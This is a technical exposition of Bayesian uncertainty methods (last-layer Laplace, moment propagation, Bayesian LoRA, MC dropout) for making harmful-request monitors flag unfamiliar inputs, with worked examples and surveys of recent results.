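In the two-feature example, the exact posterior gave the weight on Burmese script a large variance, and dropout gave it none. That monitor predicted a rating, so the variance of its output could directly measure its uncertainty. A monitor that outputs a probability of harm has to average its final sigmoid over all plausible weights. Treating the sigmoid as a CDF turns this average into a short formula.

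### Adding two noises

It is easiest to start with a normal CDF in place of the sigmoid. A unit with a standard normal threshold $T$ fires with probability $\Phi(a)$ when its pre-activation is $a$. If the weights are uncertain, $a$ is random too. Let it be Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and variance $s^2$, and independent of $T$. The average of $\Phi(a)$ is then the overall probability that $T$ is at most $a$, or that $T - a$ is at most zero. The difference of two independent Gaussians is Gaussian, here with mean $-\mu$ and variance $1 + s^2$, so

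$$\mathbb{E}[\Phi(a)] = P(T - a \le 0) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{1+s^2}}\right).$$

The sigmoid corresponds to a logistic threshold, and the sum of logistic and Gaussian noise has no such convenient distribution. In 1992, MacKay, in *The evidence framework applied to classification networks*, argued that a classifier should average its output over the posterior and proposed a simple approximation. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, derive it by replacing $\sigma(a)$ with $\Phi(\sqrt{\pi/8}\,a)$, which has the same slope at zero, 1/4. Applying the Gaussian identity and then switching back to the sigmoid gives

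$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma(a)] \approx \sigma\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{1+\pi s^2/8}}\right).$$

For a mean of $\mu = 4$, the formula gives these probabilities:

| Variance $s^2$ | Averaged probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 0.97 |
| 25 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 0.65 |

Numerical integration gives values within half a percentage point of these.

This could help with the dangerous case of a harmful Burmese request that scores 0.03, which corresponds to an output pre-activation of −3.48. If $s^2$ is above about 3.8, the averaged probability exceeds the cascade's cut-off of 0.1 and the request goes to the next check. Averaging never moves a probability across 0.5, because it shrinks $\mu$ without changing its sign, so a monitor whose only threshold is 0.5 would make the same decisions as before.

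The averaged probability also mixes two kinds of uncertainty. A value of 0.65 can come from $\mu = 4$ with a variance of $s^2 = 100$, or from $\mu = 0.63$ with no variance. An operator who wants to find unfamiliar requests, and not just doubtful ones, needs to look at $s^2$ directly.

The variance $s^2$ must come from a distribution over the weights, and the formula is only as good as that distribution. The activation function contributes only the 1 under the square root in the Gaussian identity, which is the variance of the threshold and is the same for every request. If dropout gives a Burmese request a variance of zero, for example, the averaged probability equals the ordinary one.

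### A Gaussian over the last layer

The Laplace approximation is one way to get $s^2$ from a network that has already been through training. It places a Gaussian over the trained weights and uses the curvature of the loss to set its spread. If many training examples constrain a weight, the loss rises steeply when that weight changes, so the weight gets a small variance. The cheapest version treats only the last layer as uncertain:

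1. Train the monitor with weight decay, which corresponds to a Gaussian prior with some variance $v$ on each weight.
2. Freeze the network. For each training example $i$, record the features $h_i$ that enter the last layer and the predicted probability $p_i$.
3. Compute the curvature of the loss at the trained last-layer weights $w$, which is $H = \frac{1}{v}I + \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,h_i h_i^\top$.
4. Invert this matrix to get the covariance of the weights, $\Sigma = H^{-1}$.
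5. For a new request with features $h$, compute $\mu = w^\top h$ and $s^2 = h^\top \Sigma\, h$, and put both into the formula for the averaged sigmoid.

Suppose the first of two features responds to a phrase that occurred in 100 training requests, all English and harmless. The second responds to Burmese script and was always zero in training. With a prior variance of 1, the trained weights are about −3.36 and 0. The curvature for the first weight is $1 + 100 \times 0.034 \times 0.966 \approx 4.25$, so its variance is 0.24. The second weight keeps its prior variance of 1.

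| Features of the new request | $s^2$ | Ordinary probability of harm | Averaged probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0): the phrase in an English request | 0.24 | 0.034 | 0.039 |
| (1, 3): the phrase alongside Burmese script | 9.24 | 0.034 | 0.17 |

The ordinary monitor gives these two requests the same score, but after averaging, only the second goes to the next check. Dropout at a rate of 0.1 on the same two weights gives both requests a variance of 1.25.

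The result depends on the prior, as it did for the monitor that predicted ratings. With a prior variance of 0.1 on the Burmese weight, the averaged probability would be 0.06, and the request would pass without a further check. Kristiadi and colleagues prove that raising the prior variance lowers confidence on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs. They therefore chose the variance that best combined high confidence on familiar images with low confidence on images of random noise. Choosing it this way requires some examples of unfamiliar inputs in advance.

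The method also fails if the frozen layers give a Burmese request the same features as a familiar English one, because $s^2$ is then the same too. Even so, treating more layers as uncertain may not help much. In *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?*, Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues (2026) compared last-layer treatments with ones that approximate the whole network as linear in its weights. The two gave uncertainty estimates of similar quality across regression, classification and language tasks. Their theory, which mostly concerns networks with random, untrained weights, does show an advantage for the full treatment when data points far outnumber the units in a layer, but in their experiments that advantage disappeared after training.

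The last-layer method takes little computation. Kristiadi and colleagues needed 1.7 seconds to classify a test set of photographs with it, compared with 1.2 seconds for the ordinary network and 151 seconds for a Laplace approximation that covers every layer. An engineer can also learn the Gaussian along with the weights instead of fitting it afterwards. *Efficient Analytic Uncertainty Quantification for Multi-Modal Regression* (2026) does this for a last layer with 64 features and computes $s^2$ in a single pass.

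### Why the limit is below 100%

As Hein and colleagues proved, the confidence of an ordinary ReLU classifier approaches 100% as its input grows. Kristiadi and colleagues prove that with a Gaussian over the last layer of a two-class ReLU network, confidence far from the data has a limit below 100%. Under MacKay's approximation, the limit is at most

$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{\lVert w\rVert}{\sqrt{\pi/8\;\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)}}\right),$$

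where $\lVert w\rVert$ is the length of the trained weight vector and $\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)$ is the smallest variance that the Gaussian gives to any direction in weight space.

An input moving outward along a ray eventually stays in one linear region, where the features grow in proportion to the distance. The mean $\mu$ is a weighted sum of the features, so it grows at the same rate. The variance $s^2$ is quadratic in the features, so $s$ also grows in proportion to the distance. Once $s$ is large, the 1 under the square root is negligible, and the averaged probability approaches $\sigma(\mu/(0.63\,s))$, which is constant because $\mu$ and $s$ grow at the same rate.

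The ratio determines how close that constant is to one half. The monitor with a single input $x$ had a score of $-x/2$ beyond $x = 2$. Suppose the slope of −0.5 is uncertain because the weights are. If the slope has a standard deviation of 0.1, the probability of harm far from the data approaches 0.03%, which is above the ordinary network's limit of zero but would make no difference to an operator. The limit is 17% for a standard deviation of 0.5 and 46% for a standard deviation of 5.

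*An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020), a follow-up by the same team, removes the gap by adding a Gaussian process equivalent to infinitely many extra ReLU features. The variance of this process grows with the cube of the input's distance from the origin, so $s$ grows faster than $\mu$ and the class probabilities become equal in the limit. Because distance is measured from the origin, the engineer first has to centre and scale the training data to lie near it.

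The original theorem holds for any Gaussian with some variance in every direction, even one unrelated to the training data. An engineer could satisfy its conditions by adding arbitrary Gaussian noise to the last-layer weights. The Laplace step, which the theorem doesn't require, determines whether $s^2$ reflects the monitor's training data.

Kristiadi and colleagues found that averaging over uncertain weights had a large effect on extreme inputs and a small one on realistic inputs. They trained networks to tell apart two easily confused classes of photographs and tested them on noise images scaled up by a factor of 100. The ordinary network had an average confidence of 98.9% on the noise and an AUROC of 0.11, far worse than chance. With the last-layer Laplace approximation, the confidence was 50.6% and the AUROC was 0.995. They had tuned the prior on unscaled noise, so this kind of input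 was not entirely new to the method.

With ten classes of handwritten digits and noise scaled up by 2,000, the last-layer method's confidence on the noise stayed at 99.9%, and its AUROC was only 0.096. A Laplace approximation over all the layers reduced the confidence to 55.6% and raised the AUROC to 0.97. The theorem covers only two classes, but the last-layer method's failure is the kind that a confidence limit close to 100% would produce.

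Without any scaling, the last-layer method also improved the AUROC on all eight pairs of familiar and unfamiliar image collections tested, but by only 0.006 to 0.028. For photographs against house numbers, the AUROC rose from 0.958 to 0.964. Confidence on familiar inputs can also drop sharply. In the two-class digit task, average confidence on ordinary digits fell from 99.9% to 79.4%, so a classifier that was right nearly every time would become badly underconfident.

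### Carrying variances through the network

The last-layer method treats the features as certain, whereas moment propagation tracks uncertainty through the hidden layers. Each layer receives a mean and a variance for each input and computes the means and variances of its outputs, so one pass replaces the many random passes of MC dropout. For a weighted sum $\sum_j w_j h_j$ of independent inputs, the mean is $\sum_j w_j\,\mathbb{E}[h_j]$ and the variance is $\sum_j w_j^2\,\mathrm{Var}[h_j]$. The activation function is harder to handle because it is nonlinear, so its mean output generally differs from its output at the mean input.

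Hirayama and Takamaeda-Yamazaki (2022), in *MP-GELU Bayesian Neural Networks*, adapt GELU to make this step easy. In MP-GELU, the pre-activation is Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and variance $s^2$, and the gate opens with probability $q = \Phi(\mu/s)$, the probability that the pre-activation is positive. The output then has

$$\text{mean } q\mu \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{variance } q\,s^2 + q(1-q)\,\mu^2 .$$

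The second part of the variance has the same form as the gate noise that ordinary GELU discards, $z^2\,\Phi(z)(1-\Phi(z))$, but the width of the gate now comes from the uncertainty of the input. As $s$ approaches zero, the gate becomes that of a ReLU, always open or always closed, and both parts of the variance vanish, so the output of MP-GELU is uncertain only if its input is.

Hirayama and Takamaeda-Yamazaki therefore had to put a dropout layer at the start of the network to supply variance. They report that an ordinary GELU, whose gate has a fixed width, made predictions worse in that position. This is a direct, though informal, test of using an activation function's own gate noise as a source of uncertainty.

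The calculation assumes that each pre-activation is Gaussian, which is reasonable for a sum of many small terms but less so for a sum of a few large ones. It also assumes that the gate is independent of the value passing through it, so for a pre-activation with mean 0 and variance 1, MP-GELU gives an average output of 0. A ReLU, which lets through exactly the positive values, would average 0.40.

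Many versions of moment propagation also treat the units in a layer as independent, because tracking every correlation among $n$ units takes on the order of $n^2$ numbers. Suppose two units always carry the same random value, with variance 1, and the next unit gives them weights of 5 and −5. Their contributions cancel, so the true variance is 0, but the independent calculation gives $25 + 25 = 50$. With weights of 5 and 5, the true variance is 100 and the calculation again gives 50. Ignoring correlations could make an unfamiliar request look familiar, or the reverse.

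In their main experiments, Hirayama and Takamaeda-Yamazaki did track the correlations. They trained small networks on 100 points between −0.5 and 0.5, and the predicted variance rose outside that range. As with the carbon dioxide data, the unfamiliar inputs were larger in magnitude, so the plot doesn't show whether unfamiliarity or size raised the variance. On nine standard regression datasets, MP-GELU networks had slightly better log-likelihoods than ReLU networks and ran 27% faster on average. The ReLU networks had more dropout layers, so the activation function may not account for the whole difference. The test involved no unfamiliar data.

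An engineer can also add the variance at the activation function by storing training data there. In *Activation-Space Uncertainty Quantification for Pretrained Networks*, Bergna, Depeweg and colleagues (2026) save pre-activations from the training set and attach a Gaussian process to each unit. Its mean is the original activation function, so predictions don't change. Its variance grows with distance from the saved values, so the familiarity signal comes from that distance rather than from the CDF inside the activation. They then carry the variances forward, treating units as independent and multiplying each variance by the square of the activation function's slope. A ReLU that is off has a slope of zero, so the calculation discards any variance from earlier layers at that unit. They report that the method matched or beat comparable ones in calibration and OOD detection.

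### Features of fixed length

The guarantee of Kristiadi and colleagues concerns inputs that grow without limit, but transformers, the networks behind current language models, largely prevent such growth in their internal vectors. *Sphere Retraction Normalizations* (2026) explains that RMSNorm moves a vector of $d$ features onto a sphere of radius $\sqrt{d}$, and learned factors then stretch it into an ellipsoid. LayerNorm, an older alternative, does the same after subtracting the average of the features. *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (2024) finds that this subtraction makes little difference in trained language models, because on average their hidden vectors already have almost no component for it to remove.

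In a last layer that reads normalised features, $\mu$ and $s$ are both bounded, so the theorem about the limit is of little use. The variance can still depend on the direction of the feature vector. With two features and no stretching, every vector has a length of 1.41 after RMSNorm. If (1.41, 0) is common in the training data and (0, 1.41) is absent, a Gaussian over the last layer's weights can give the second a larger variance.

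Bounded features don't guarantee modest confidence either. RMSNorm without a learned gain gives a vector of 4,096 features a length of 64. If a probe's weight vector has a length of 0.1, its score can reach 6.4, which the sigmoid converts to a probability of 99.8%. A probe that reads activations before normalisation doesn't have this bound.

*Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves a related result for infinitely wide networks trained to convergence. With a single LayerNorm anywhere in the network, the expected output is bounded for every input. Without one, some training sets lead to outputs that grow without limit. In experiments with small ReLU networks, the outputs of ordinary networks continued the trend at the edge of the data, while those of networks with a LayerNorm soon levelled off. This prevents absurd predictions, but a monitor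 whose output levels off at a confident "harmless" is still wrong about a harmful request. The same theory bounds the variance before training, so distance from the data alone can't make the uncertainty arbitrarily large.

### Bayesian adapters for language models

A modern language model has too many weights for a full covariance matrix. Engineers often adapt such models with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each weight matrix $W_0$ and learns a small correction, the product $BA$ of two thin matrices. A Bayesian adapter puts a distribution over only the adapter's weights. Laplace-LoRA fits a Gaussian around a trained adapter, while BLoB learns a mean and a variance for each weight in $A$ during training.

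*Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) compared these methods on Qwen3 models of several sizes. The table shows the expected calibration error, in per cent, on familiar multiple-choice science questions. Temperature scaling, the simplest method, divides all the scores by one number chosen on held-out data.

| Method | 0.6 billion weights | 4 billion | 8 billion | 14 billion |
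|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adapter | 36.3 | 10.0 | 7.9 | 5.7 |
| Temperature scaling | 8.4 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 1.9 |
| MC dropout, 10 passes | 34.8 | 10.0 | 7.9 | 5.7 |
| Ensemble of 10 adapters | 24.5 | 7.6 | 6.5 | 4.9 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 5.7 | 31.9 | 42.9 | 45.7 |
| BLoB | 4.5 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 3.4 |

Laplace-LoRA did well on the smallest model and very badly on the larger ones. With Laplace-LoRA, the 14-billion-parameter model answered 90% of the questions correctly, so its calibration error of 45.7% must come mostly from underconfidence. Excessive variance causes underconfidence, just as a variance of 100 turned 0.98 into 0.65. On another set of science questions, the error for the 8-billion-parameter model was only 7.1%, so the problem varies with the data. Samplawski and colleagues also found that Laplace-LoRA's memory use grew steeply with model size.

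The Bayesian methods helped most when training data were scarce. With 160 training examples of a common-sense reasoning task, BLoB cut the 8-billion-parameter model's calibration error from 26.4% to 12.6%. With 10,234 examples, BLoB's error was 3.5% and the ordinary adapter's was 5.3%. A safety monitor trained on tens of thousands of English prompts is closer to the second case, at least for English requests.

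To test the methods on unfamiliar inputs, Samplawski and colleagues added heavy noise to medical scans and had an 8-billion-parameter vision model answer yes-or-no questions about them. When the model was wrong, Laplace-LoRA and BLoB were much less confident than the ordinary adapter. Temperature scaling was competitive here too, even though with two possible answers it doesn't change the order of the confidences and so can't improve the AUROC. Low confidence on noisy scans is therefore weak evidence that a method detects unfamiliar inputs, unless its confidence on clean scans stays high.

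*Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) tested calibration on questions from new subjects. A Laplace approximation fitted after training had the lowest calibration error on familiar questions and on slightly different ones. On four subjects that differed more, an adapter that learned its uncertainty during training did best in computer science, law and health, and the Laplace approximation did best in engineering. Accuracy can also fall sharply on unfamiliar questions. In *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (2026), a Llama model with MC dropout answered 87% of familiar science questions correctly but only 47% of questions from a physics test.

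These comparisons mostly measure calibration. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of uncertainty methods for language models, lists calibration as the only kind of evaluation for Laplace-LoRA, BLoB and MC dropout. Samplawski and colleagues report accuracy and three measures of how good the probabilities are, but no AUROC for distinguishing familiar from unfamiliar inputs. An operator who wants to flag Burmese requests would have to measure separately how well these methods detect them.

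In the same benchmark, MC dropout barely changed the calibration of an ordinary adapter, even with ten passes. It was more useful for choosing which examples to label next. In a task that matched plotted curves to equations, it performed about as well as BLoB, and both reached better log-likelihoods than the ordinary adapter. The spread across dropout passes can therefore contain some useful information in a large model even when averaging the passes does little for calibration.

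## What happens to dropout uncertainty in large language models

MC dropout samples thinned versions of a network that has learned to work with missing units. Many large language models were trained without dropout, so a monitor built on one of them may have no dropout to switch back on.

### Models trained without dropout

Dropout rates in language models have fallen over the years. Hinton and colleagues dropped half of the hidden units in 2012. The early language models BERT, GPT-2 and T5 used a rate of 0.1, and the developers of LLaMA reported no dropout in 2023. Dropout helps prevent overfitting, which is most likely when a network trains on the same examples many times. In pretraining, the first stage in which a language model learns to predict text, a large model is usually trained on each document only once, so it has little chance to memorise it.

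In *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025) pretrained models with and without dropout to test whether it still helps under these conditions. They used BERT-base, which has 110 million parameters, and Pythia models with 160 million and 1.4 billion. The dropout rates were 0, 0.1 and 0.3, and some runs used dropout only for the first 35% of training. The models trained without any dropout predicted new text better. The Pythia models without it were also better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, and the BERT models without it were better at answering questions and marginally better at judging whether one sentence follows from another. Using dropout only early in training also did some harm.

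Overfitting is a danger again during fine-tuning, the shorter stage that adapts a model to a task such as monitoring, because developers often go through a small dataset several times. Liu, Bauer and Manning themselves turned dropout on for this stage. But when an engineer fine-tunes only a low-rank adapter, dropout may act on the adapter alone. The billions of frozen weights then give the same results on every pass, which may help explain why MC dropout had so little effect on the adapters that Samplawski and colleagues tested.

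### Dropout added after training

An engineer can also add dropout to a model that has none. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *When Are Teacher Tokens Reliable?* to get MC dropout scores from Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters. The building blocks of current Qwen and Llama models contain no dropout module, so the researchers attached hooks, small pieces of code that intercept a layer's output, to the last four layers. On each of five passes, the hooks set about 10% of the values to zero at random.

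If dropout is switched on only at inference, the passes give different outputs, and the engineer can still compute a variance or a mutual information. But Gal and Ghahramani's Bayesian argument no longer applies, because it requires a training objective that averages the loss over dropout masks. Ordinary pretraining minimises only the loss of the full network. How well the thinned networks fit the data doesn't affect the weights, so there is no reason to treat those networks as plausible alternatives given the data.

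Without that argument, the spread is a measure of sensitivity. Let $f$ be the monitor's score and $h_j$ the values that the hooks mask at rate $p$. If the noise is small, the variance across passes is approximately

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\sum_j h_j^2\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial h_j}\right)^2 .$$

A value contributes a lot if it is large and the score is sensitive to it. For a linear last layer, the slope $\partial f/\partial h_j$ is the weight $w_j$, which gives the same formula as before.

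The approximation holds whether or not the model was trained with dropout. But dropout training penalises this variance on the training inputs, which gave some hope that the variance would be larger on unfamiliar ones. Without dropout in training, nothing specifically keeps the variance low on familiar inputs.

In the earlier example of two features that are always equal, weights of 10 and −9 are as good as weights of 0.5 and 0.5 if training uses neither dropout nor weight decay. If an engineer adds dropout at a rate of 0.1 after training, the variance across passes is 20.1 for the first pair and 0.06 for the second. The first network would look extremely uncertain about an input that appeared many times in training and that it always gets right.

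A sensitivity test can still be useful. If a verdict flips when dropout removes a tenth of the values, the operator may want a second opinion. The amount of dropout needed to flip a verdict could also serve as the score that triggers an alarm. But only experiments can show whether verdicts are more sensitive to dropout on unfamiliar requests.

### Accuracy with dropout on

A network trained without dropout may also depend more on each of its units. Liu, Bauer and Manning found that one method of editing stored facts worked better on BERT models trained without dropout. They suggest that dropout leads a network to store several independent copies of a fact, which are harder to change. If they are right, a model trained without dropout has fewer copies of each fact, and a dropout mask is more likely to delete something the model needs.

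Accuracy can fall even in models whose developers did use dropout. In *Dropout Robustness and Cognitive Profiling of Transformer Models via Stochastic Inference*, Caiado and Hahsler (2026) tested 19 language models, including versions of BERT and GPT-2. They fine-tuned each model on 800 examples to make true-or-false judgments, then tested it on 200 more. Half of the examples paired a question with a right or wrong answer, which they call a memory task. The other half paired a scene description with a right or wrong continuation, which they call reasoning. They compared five dropout settings, ranging from no dropout to a rate of 0.6 throughout the network, and ran each model 100 times on each test item.

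With dropout at a rate of 0.1, 10 of the 19 models were less accurate than without it. The worst result came from a version of RoBERTa that other developers had already fine-tuned to answer questions. Its accuracy fell from 73.5% to 49.7%, which is no better than guessing. Its accuracy had a standard deviation of 3.1 percentage points across passes. Flipping a coin for each of 200 items would give 3.5 points, so many of its answers must have changed from pass to pass. If a monitor's passes disagree this much on ordinary English requests, disagreement can hardly be used to identify a Burmese request.

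The average effect was much smaller. Across all 19 models, accuracy at a dropout rate of 0.1 fell from 80.4% to 79.2% on the memory task and from 50.8% to 49.2% on the reasoning task. These figures are also from single noisy passes. MC dropout normally averages predictions across passes before choosing an answer, which may recover some of the loss.

Some of the differences may not come from dropout at test time. The five largest falls add up to about 60 percentage points, but the total for all 19 models fell by only about 27. The other 14 models must therefore have gained about 33 points between them, and noise seldom makes a network more accurate. Caiado and Hahsler set the dropout rates before loading each model, and they do not say what rate they used for fine-tuning. If they fine-tuned each model again for every setting, ordinary variation between training runs could have raised some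 accuracies and lowered others, and a failed run could explain the 49.7%.

Higher rates did more damage, and with a rate of 0.6 throughout the network, average accuracy on the memory task was 53.3%. Caiado and Hahsler describe this loss as 25.9 points in their results, 27 points in their abstract and 8.7 points in their conclusion. The first figure is relative to a rate of 0.1 and the second to no dropout, but the third matches neither. Accuracy on the reasoning task barely changed, and they conclude from this that reasoning is robust to dropout. However, that accuracy was already close to chance without dropout, so it had almost no room to fall.

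All 19 models are small by current standards, with about 4 million to 355 million parameters, and the experiment included no unfamiliar inputs. The results are a good reason to check a monitor's accuracy with dropout on, but they don't show whether the spread across passes can detect anything.

### Gains in calibration and accuracy

Two other experiments with models of this size were more favourable to MC dropout. *UAT-LITE* (Hossain, Roy Dipta and colleagues, 2026) applied it to BERT. The method measures how much each word's vector varies between dropout passes and shrinks the attention scores of the words that vary most, so that they have less influence on the result. The table shows the expected calibration error, averaged over question answering, entailment and film-review classification.

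| Method | Average calibration error |
|---|---|
| BERT, no treatment | 10.7% |
| MC dropout, rate 0.1, 5 passes | 10.1% |
| MC dropout, rates of 0.1 to 0.3 in different parts of the network | 11.6% |
| MC dropout, 10 passes | 8.9% |
| UAT-LITE, 10 passes | 9.6% |
| Ensemble of five | 8.9% |
| Temperature scaling | 3.7% |
| UAT-LITE with temperature scaling | 3.8% |

UAT-LITE reduced the average calibration error by about 10%, although the abstract gives about 20%. On film reviews it slightly increased the error. Plain MC dropout with ten passes was better calibrated than UAT-LITE on all three tasks, so the changes to attention did not improve calibration in this comparison. With higher dropout rates in some parts of the network, MC dropout was worse than no treatment. Temperature scaling cut the error by two thirds.

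Hossain and colleagues also tested the models on data from other sources, including ANLI, a set of 3,200 entailment questions designed to defeat common shortcuts. The untreated model got only 31% of them right and made about 480 errors with a confidence of at least 90%. UAT-LITE reduced these confident errors to about 420, MC dropout to about 350, and temperature scaling to about 130.

Fewer confident errors would make a monitor safer, but a detector also has to avoid flagging familiar inputs. The reported results allow a rough check of a rule that flags every question on which the model's confidence is below 90%. Without dropout, this rule would flag 80% of the ANLI questions and 61% of the familiar ones. With MC dropout, it would flag 85% and 70%. Averaging over passes lowered confidence on both sets and did not widen the gap between them. This check uses the confidence of the averaged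 prediction, so the spread across passes could still separate the two sets better.

The second experiment is about hallucinations, statements that a model's source material does not support. Chundru and Biswas (2026), in *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned the language model DeBERTa on 21,000 examples to recognise them. On 4,500 test examples, averaging 20 dropout passes raised its accuracy from 91.3% to 93.2%, or about 85 more correct classifications, with no extra training. The AUROC for telling hallucinated answers from faithful ones hardly changed, from 0.977 to 0.978, so the passes left the ranking of the answers almost the same and mainly moved some scores across the cut-off. Choosing a better cut-off for the model without dropout averaging might have achieved part of the gain.

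They then gave the detector biomedical claims from a dataset called SciFact without retraining it. It labelled nearly all of them as hallucinated, and its AUROC fell to 0.515, barely above chance. A useful uncertainty estimate should rise on unfamiliar inputs like these. Chundru and Biswas could have tested this, since they define epistemic uncertainty as the standard deviation across passes, but they don't report that figure for SciFact.

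Their attempts to repair the detector are also relevant to a monitor that has just received its first Burmese requests. Fine-tuning DeBERTa on 484 labelled SciFact examples gave an AUROC of only 0.582. With the same examples, PubMedBERT, which was pretrained on medical papers, reached 0.808. A few hundred labelled Burmese requests may therefore help much more if the monitor's underlying language model was pretrained on Burmese text.

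### Disagreement in larger networks

Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, found less disagreement among the plausible versions of a larger network, even though a larger network can fit the same training data in more ways. They trained image classifiers with two hidden layers, varying the layer width and the number of training images. They measured mutual information for ensembles of ten networks and for MC dropout with a rate of 0.5 and 30 passes. On handwritten digits, mutual information fell as the networks got wider, with both methods. On photographs, it was low in wide networks with few training images, where they had expected it to be highest.

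For ensembles, Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, offers an explanation based on averaging. Suppose that half of all networks trained on some English data would give a certain Burmese request a 0.1 probability of harm, and the other half 0.9. Single networks then disagree strongly, but if each monitor averages many such networks, every monitor's output is close to 0.5. The figures below are calculated for this example.

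| Networks averaged in each monitor | Standard deviation between monitors | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.53 bits |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.13 bits |
| 16 | 0.10 | 0.03 bits |
| 64 | 0.05 | 0.007 bits |

The networks themselves disagree as much as ever. Their total disagreement splits into two parts,

$$I_{\text{all networks}} = I_{\text{between monitors}} + I_{\text{within monitors}},$$

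and averaging moves it from the first part to the second, where someone who sees only the monitors' outputs can't measure it. Kirsch proves that the first part goes to zero as each monitor averages more networks.

Kirsch hypothesizes that something similar happens inside a single large network. A wide layer adds up the contributions of many units, so it may act like an average over many smaller networks. Separately trained wide networks would then agree with one another for the same reason the monitors in the table do. Kirsch notes that there may be other explanations.

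Detection can improve even when disagreement falls. Kirsch trained ensembles of ten digit classifiers at several widths and tested them on digits and on pictures of clothing. In the wider networks, mutual information was lower on both, and its averages on the two were closer together, but the AUROC for telling clothing from digits was slightly higher. An operator who moved to a wider monitor would need a new threshold but could still detect the clothing.

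In another experiment, detection did get worse. Kirsch divided 24 image classifiers into groups, averaged the predictions in each group, and used the disagreement between groups to detect images of house numbers. As the groups grew from one network to twelve, the AUROC slowly declined. But the number of groups also fell from 24 to two, and two groups give a cruder measure of disagreement, so averaging may not be the only cause.

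The random effects of dropout masks partly cancel out when a layer's units are averaged, and they cancel out more completely with more units. The argument about averages of separately trained networks does not apply directly, because all dropout passes share one set of weights. By the formula of Osband and colleagues, if the units contribute equally to the average, a dropout rate of 0.1 gives a standard deviation of 3.3% of the output with 100 units and 0.33% with 10,000. These percentages are the same for an English request as for a Burmese one, so width alone would not change which of the two has the larger relative spread.

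Fellaji and Pennerath provide the direct evidence on detection with dropout. On digits, unfamiliar pictures had higher mutual information than familiar ones at every network size they tried. The gap narrowed in wider networks, but less visibly than it did with ensembles. On photographs, dropout and ensembles both had an AUROC below 0.5 in large networks with few training images and in small networks with many. Detection worked well in large networks with plenty of data, which is the case most like a modern language model.

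These are image classifiers with two hidden layers, and we can only conjecture that dropout behaves the same way in a language model with billions of parameters. Ou and colleagues did find that larger language models had lower uncertainty across the methods they compared on open-weight models. But larger models also answer more questions correctly, so a good uncertainty estimate should show some of that decline.

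Kirsch recovered some of the hidden disagreement. He extracted ten smaller networks from a single wide digit classifier by learning masks that were as different as possible while keeping each network accurate. The ten networks had almost as much mutual information as an ensemble of ten separately trained networks of the original width. Dropout also extracts smaller networks with masks, but it chooses the masks at random rather than for accuracy or difference. The extracted ensemble's uncertainty was still worse at detecting images of clothing than the ordinary softmax entropy of the original network.

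### The cost of repeated passes

Running $T$ dropout passes can take more than $T$ times as long as one ordinary pass. Hossain and colleagues timed UAT-LITE on an Nvidia A100 chip with batches of 32 texts, each 128 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). Ordinary BERT took 62.9 milliseconds per batch. UAT-LITE, which makes ten passes one after another and also adjusts the attention scores, took 1,426.9 milliseconds, or 22.7 times as long.

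For a company with a million requests of this length a day, that is 31,250 batches.

| Method | Time on one chip, per day |
|---|---|
| One ordinary pass | 33 minutes |
| Ten passes at the ordinary speed | 5.5 hours |
| UAT-LITE | 12.4 hours |

BERT-base is small enough that even the last slowdown is practical. A guard model with 8 billion parameters is about 70 times as large, so the same slowdown could mean using dozens of chips instead of one or two.

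Restricting dropout to the last layers saves computation. With dropout in the last $k$ of $L$ similar layers, the cost relative to one pass is

$$1 + (T-1)\,\frac{k}{L}.$$

In a model with 36 layers and dropout in the last four, five passes take about 1.4 times as much computation as one, and 100 passes take 12 times as much. This is less than running the whole model each time, but all the passes share the features from the first 32 layers. If those layers turn a Burmese request into something that looks like a harmless English one, dropout in the later layers can't reveal that the request was unfamiliar.

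The comparison is less favourable for an activation probe, because the language model computes the activations anyway and an ordinary probe adds almost no computation. Dropout inside the language model would require rerunning at least part of it for every pass. Dropout in the probe alone would take little computation, but it would measure only the size of the weighted features.

Hossain and colleagues suggest using the repeated passes only for low-confidence or high-risk inputs. That would work for a request that scores 0.5. But the harmful Burmese request scores 0.03, which counts as high confidence, so a rule based on confidence would never select it.

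MC dropout also requires access to the model's weights, so a company that rents its monitor through an online service can't use it. In their survey, Ou and colleagues class MC dropout as a method that needs full training and a lot of computation. Most of the methods they list that compare several generated answers need neither access to the weights nor training.

### Wording and content

A monitor that outputs a single probability of harm can vary only in that number between passes. A language model that writes its answer can also vary in its wording. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026), a survey of uncertainty methods for language models, gives the example of "10 cents" and "$0.10", which are different tokens but the same answer.

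Suppose a model gives "10 cents" a probability of 0.9 and "$0.10" a probability of 0.1 on one dropout pass, and the reverse on another. Averaged over the two passes, each phrase has a probability of 0.5, which gives an entropy of 1 bit. Each pass alone has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the mutual information is 0.53 bits, which is usually read as high uncertainty from lack of knowledge. But if we first add up the probabilities of phrases with the same meaning, both passes give ten cents a probability of 1, and the mutual information is zero.

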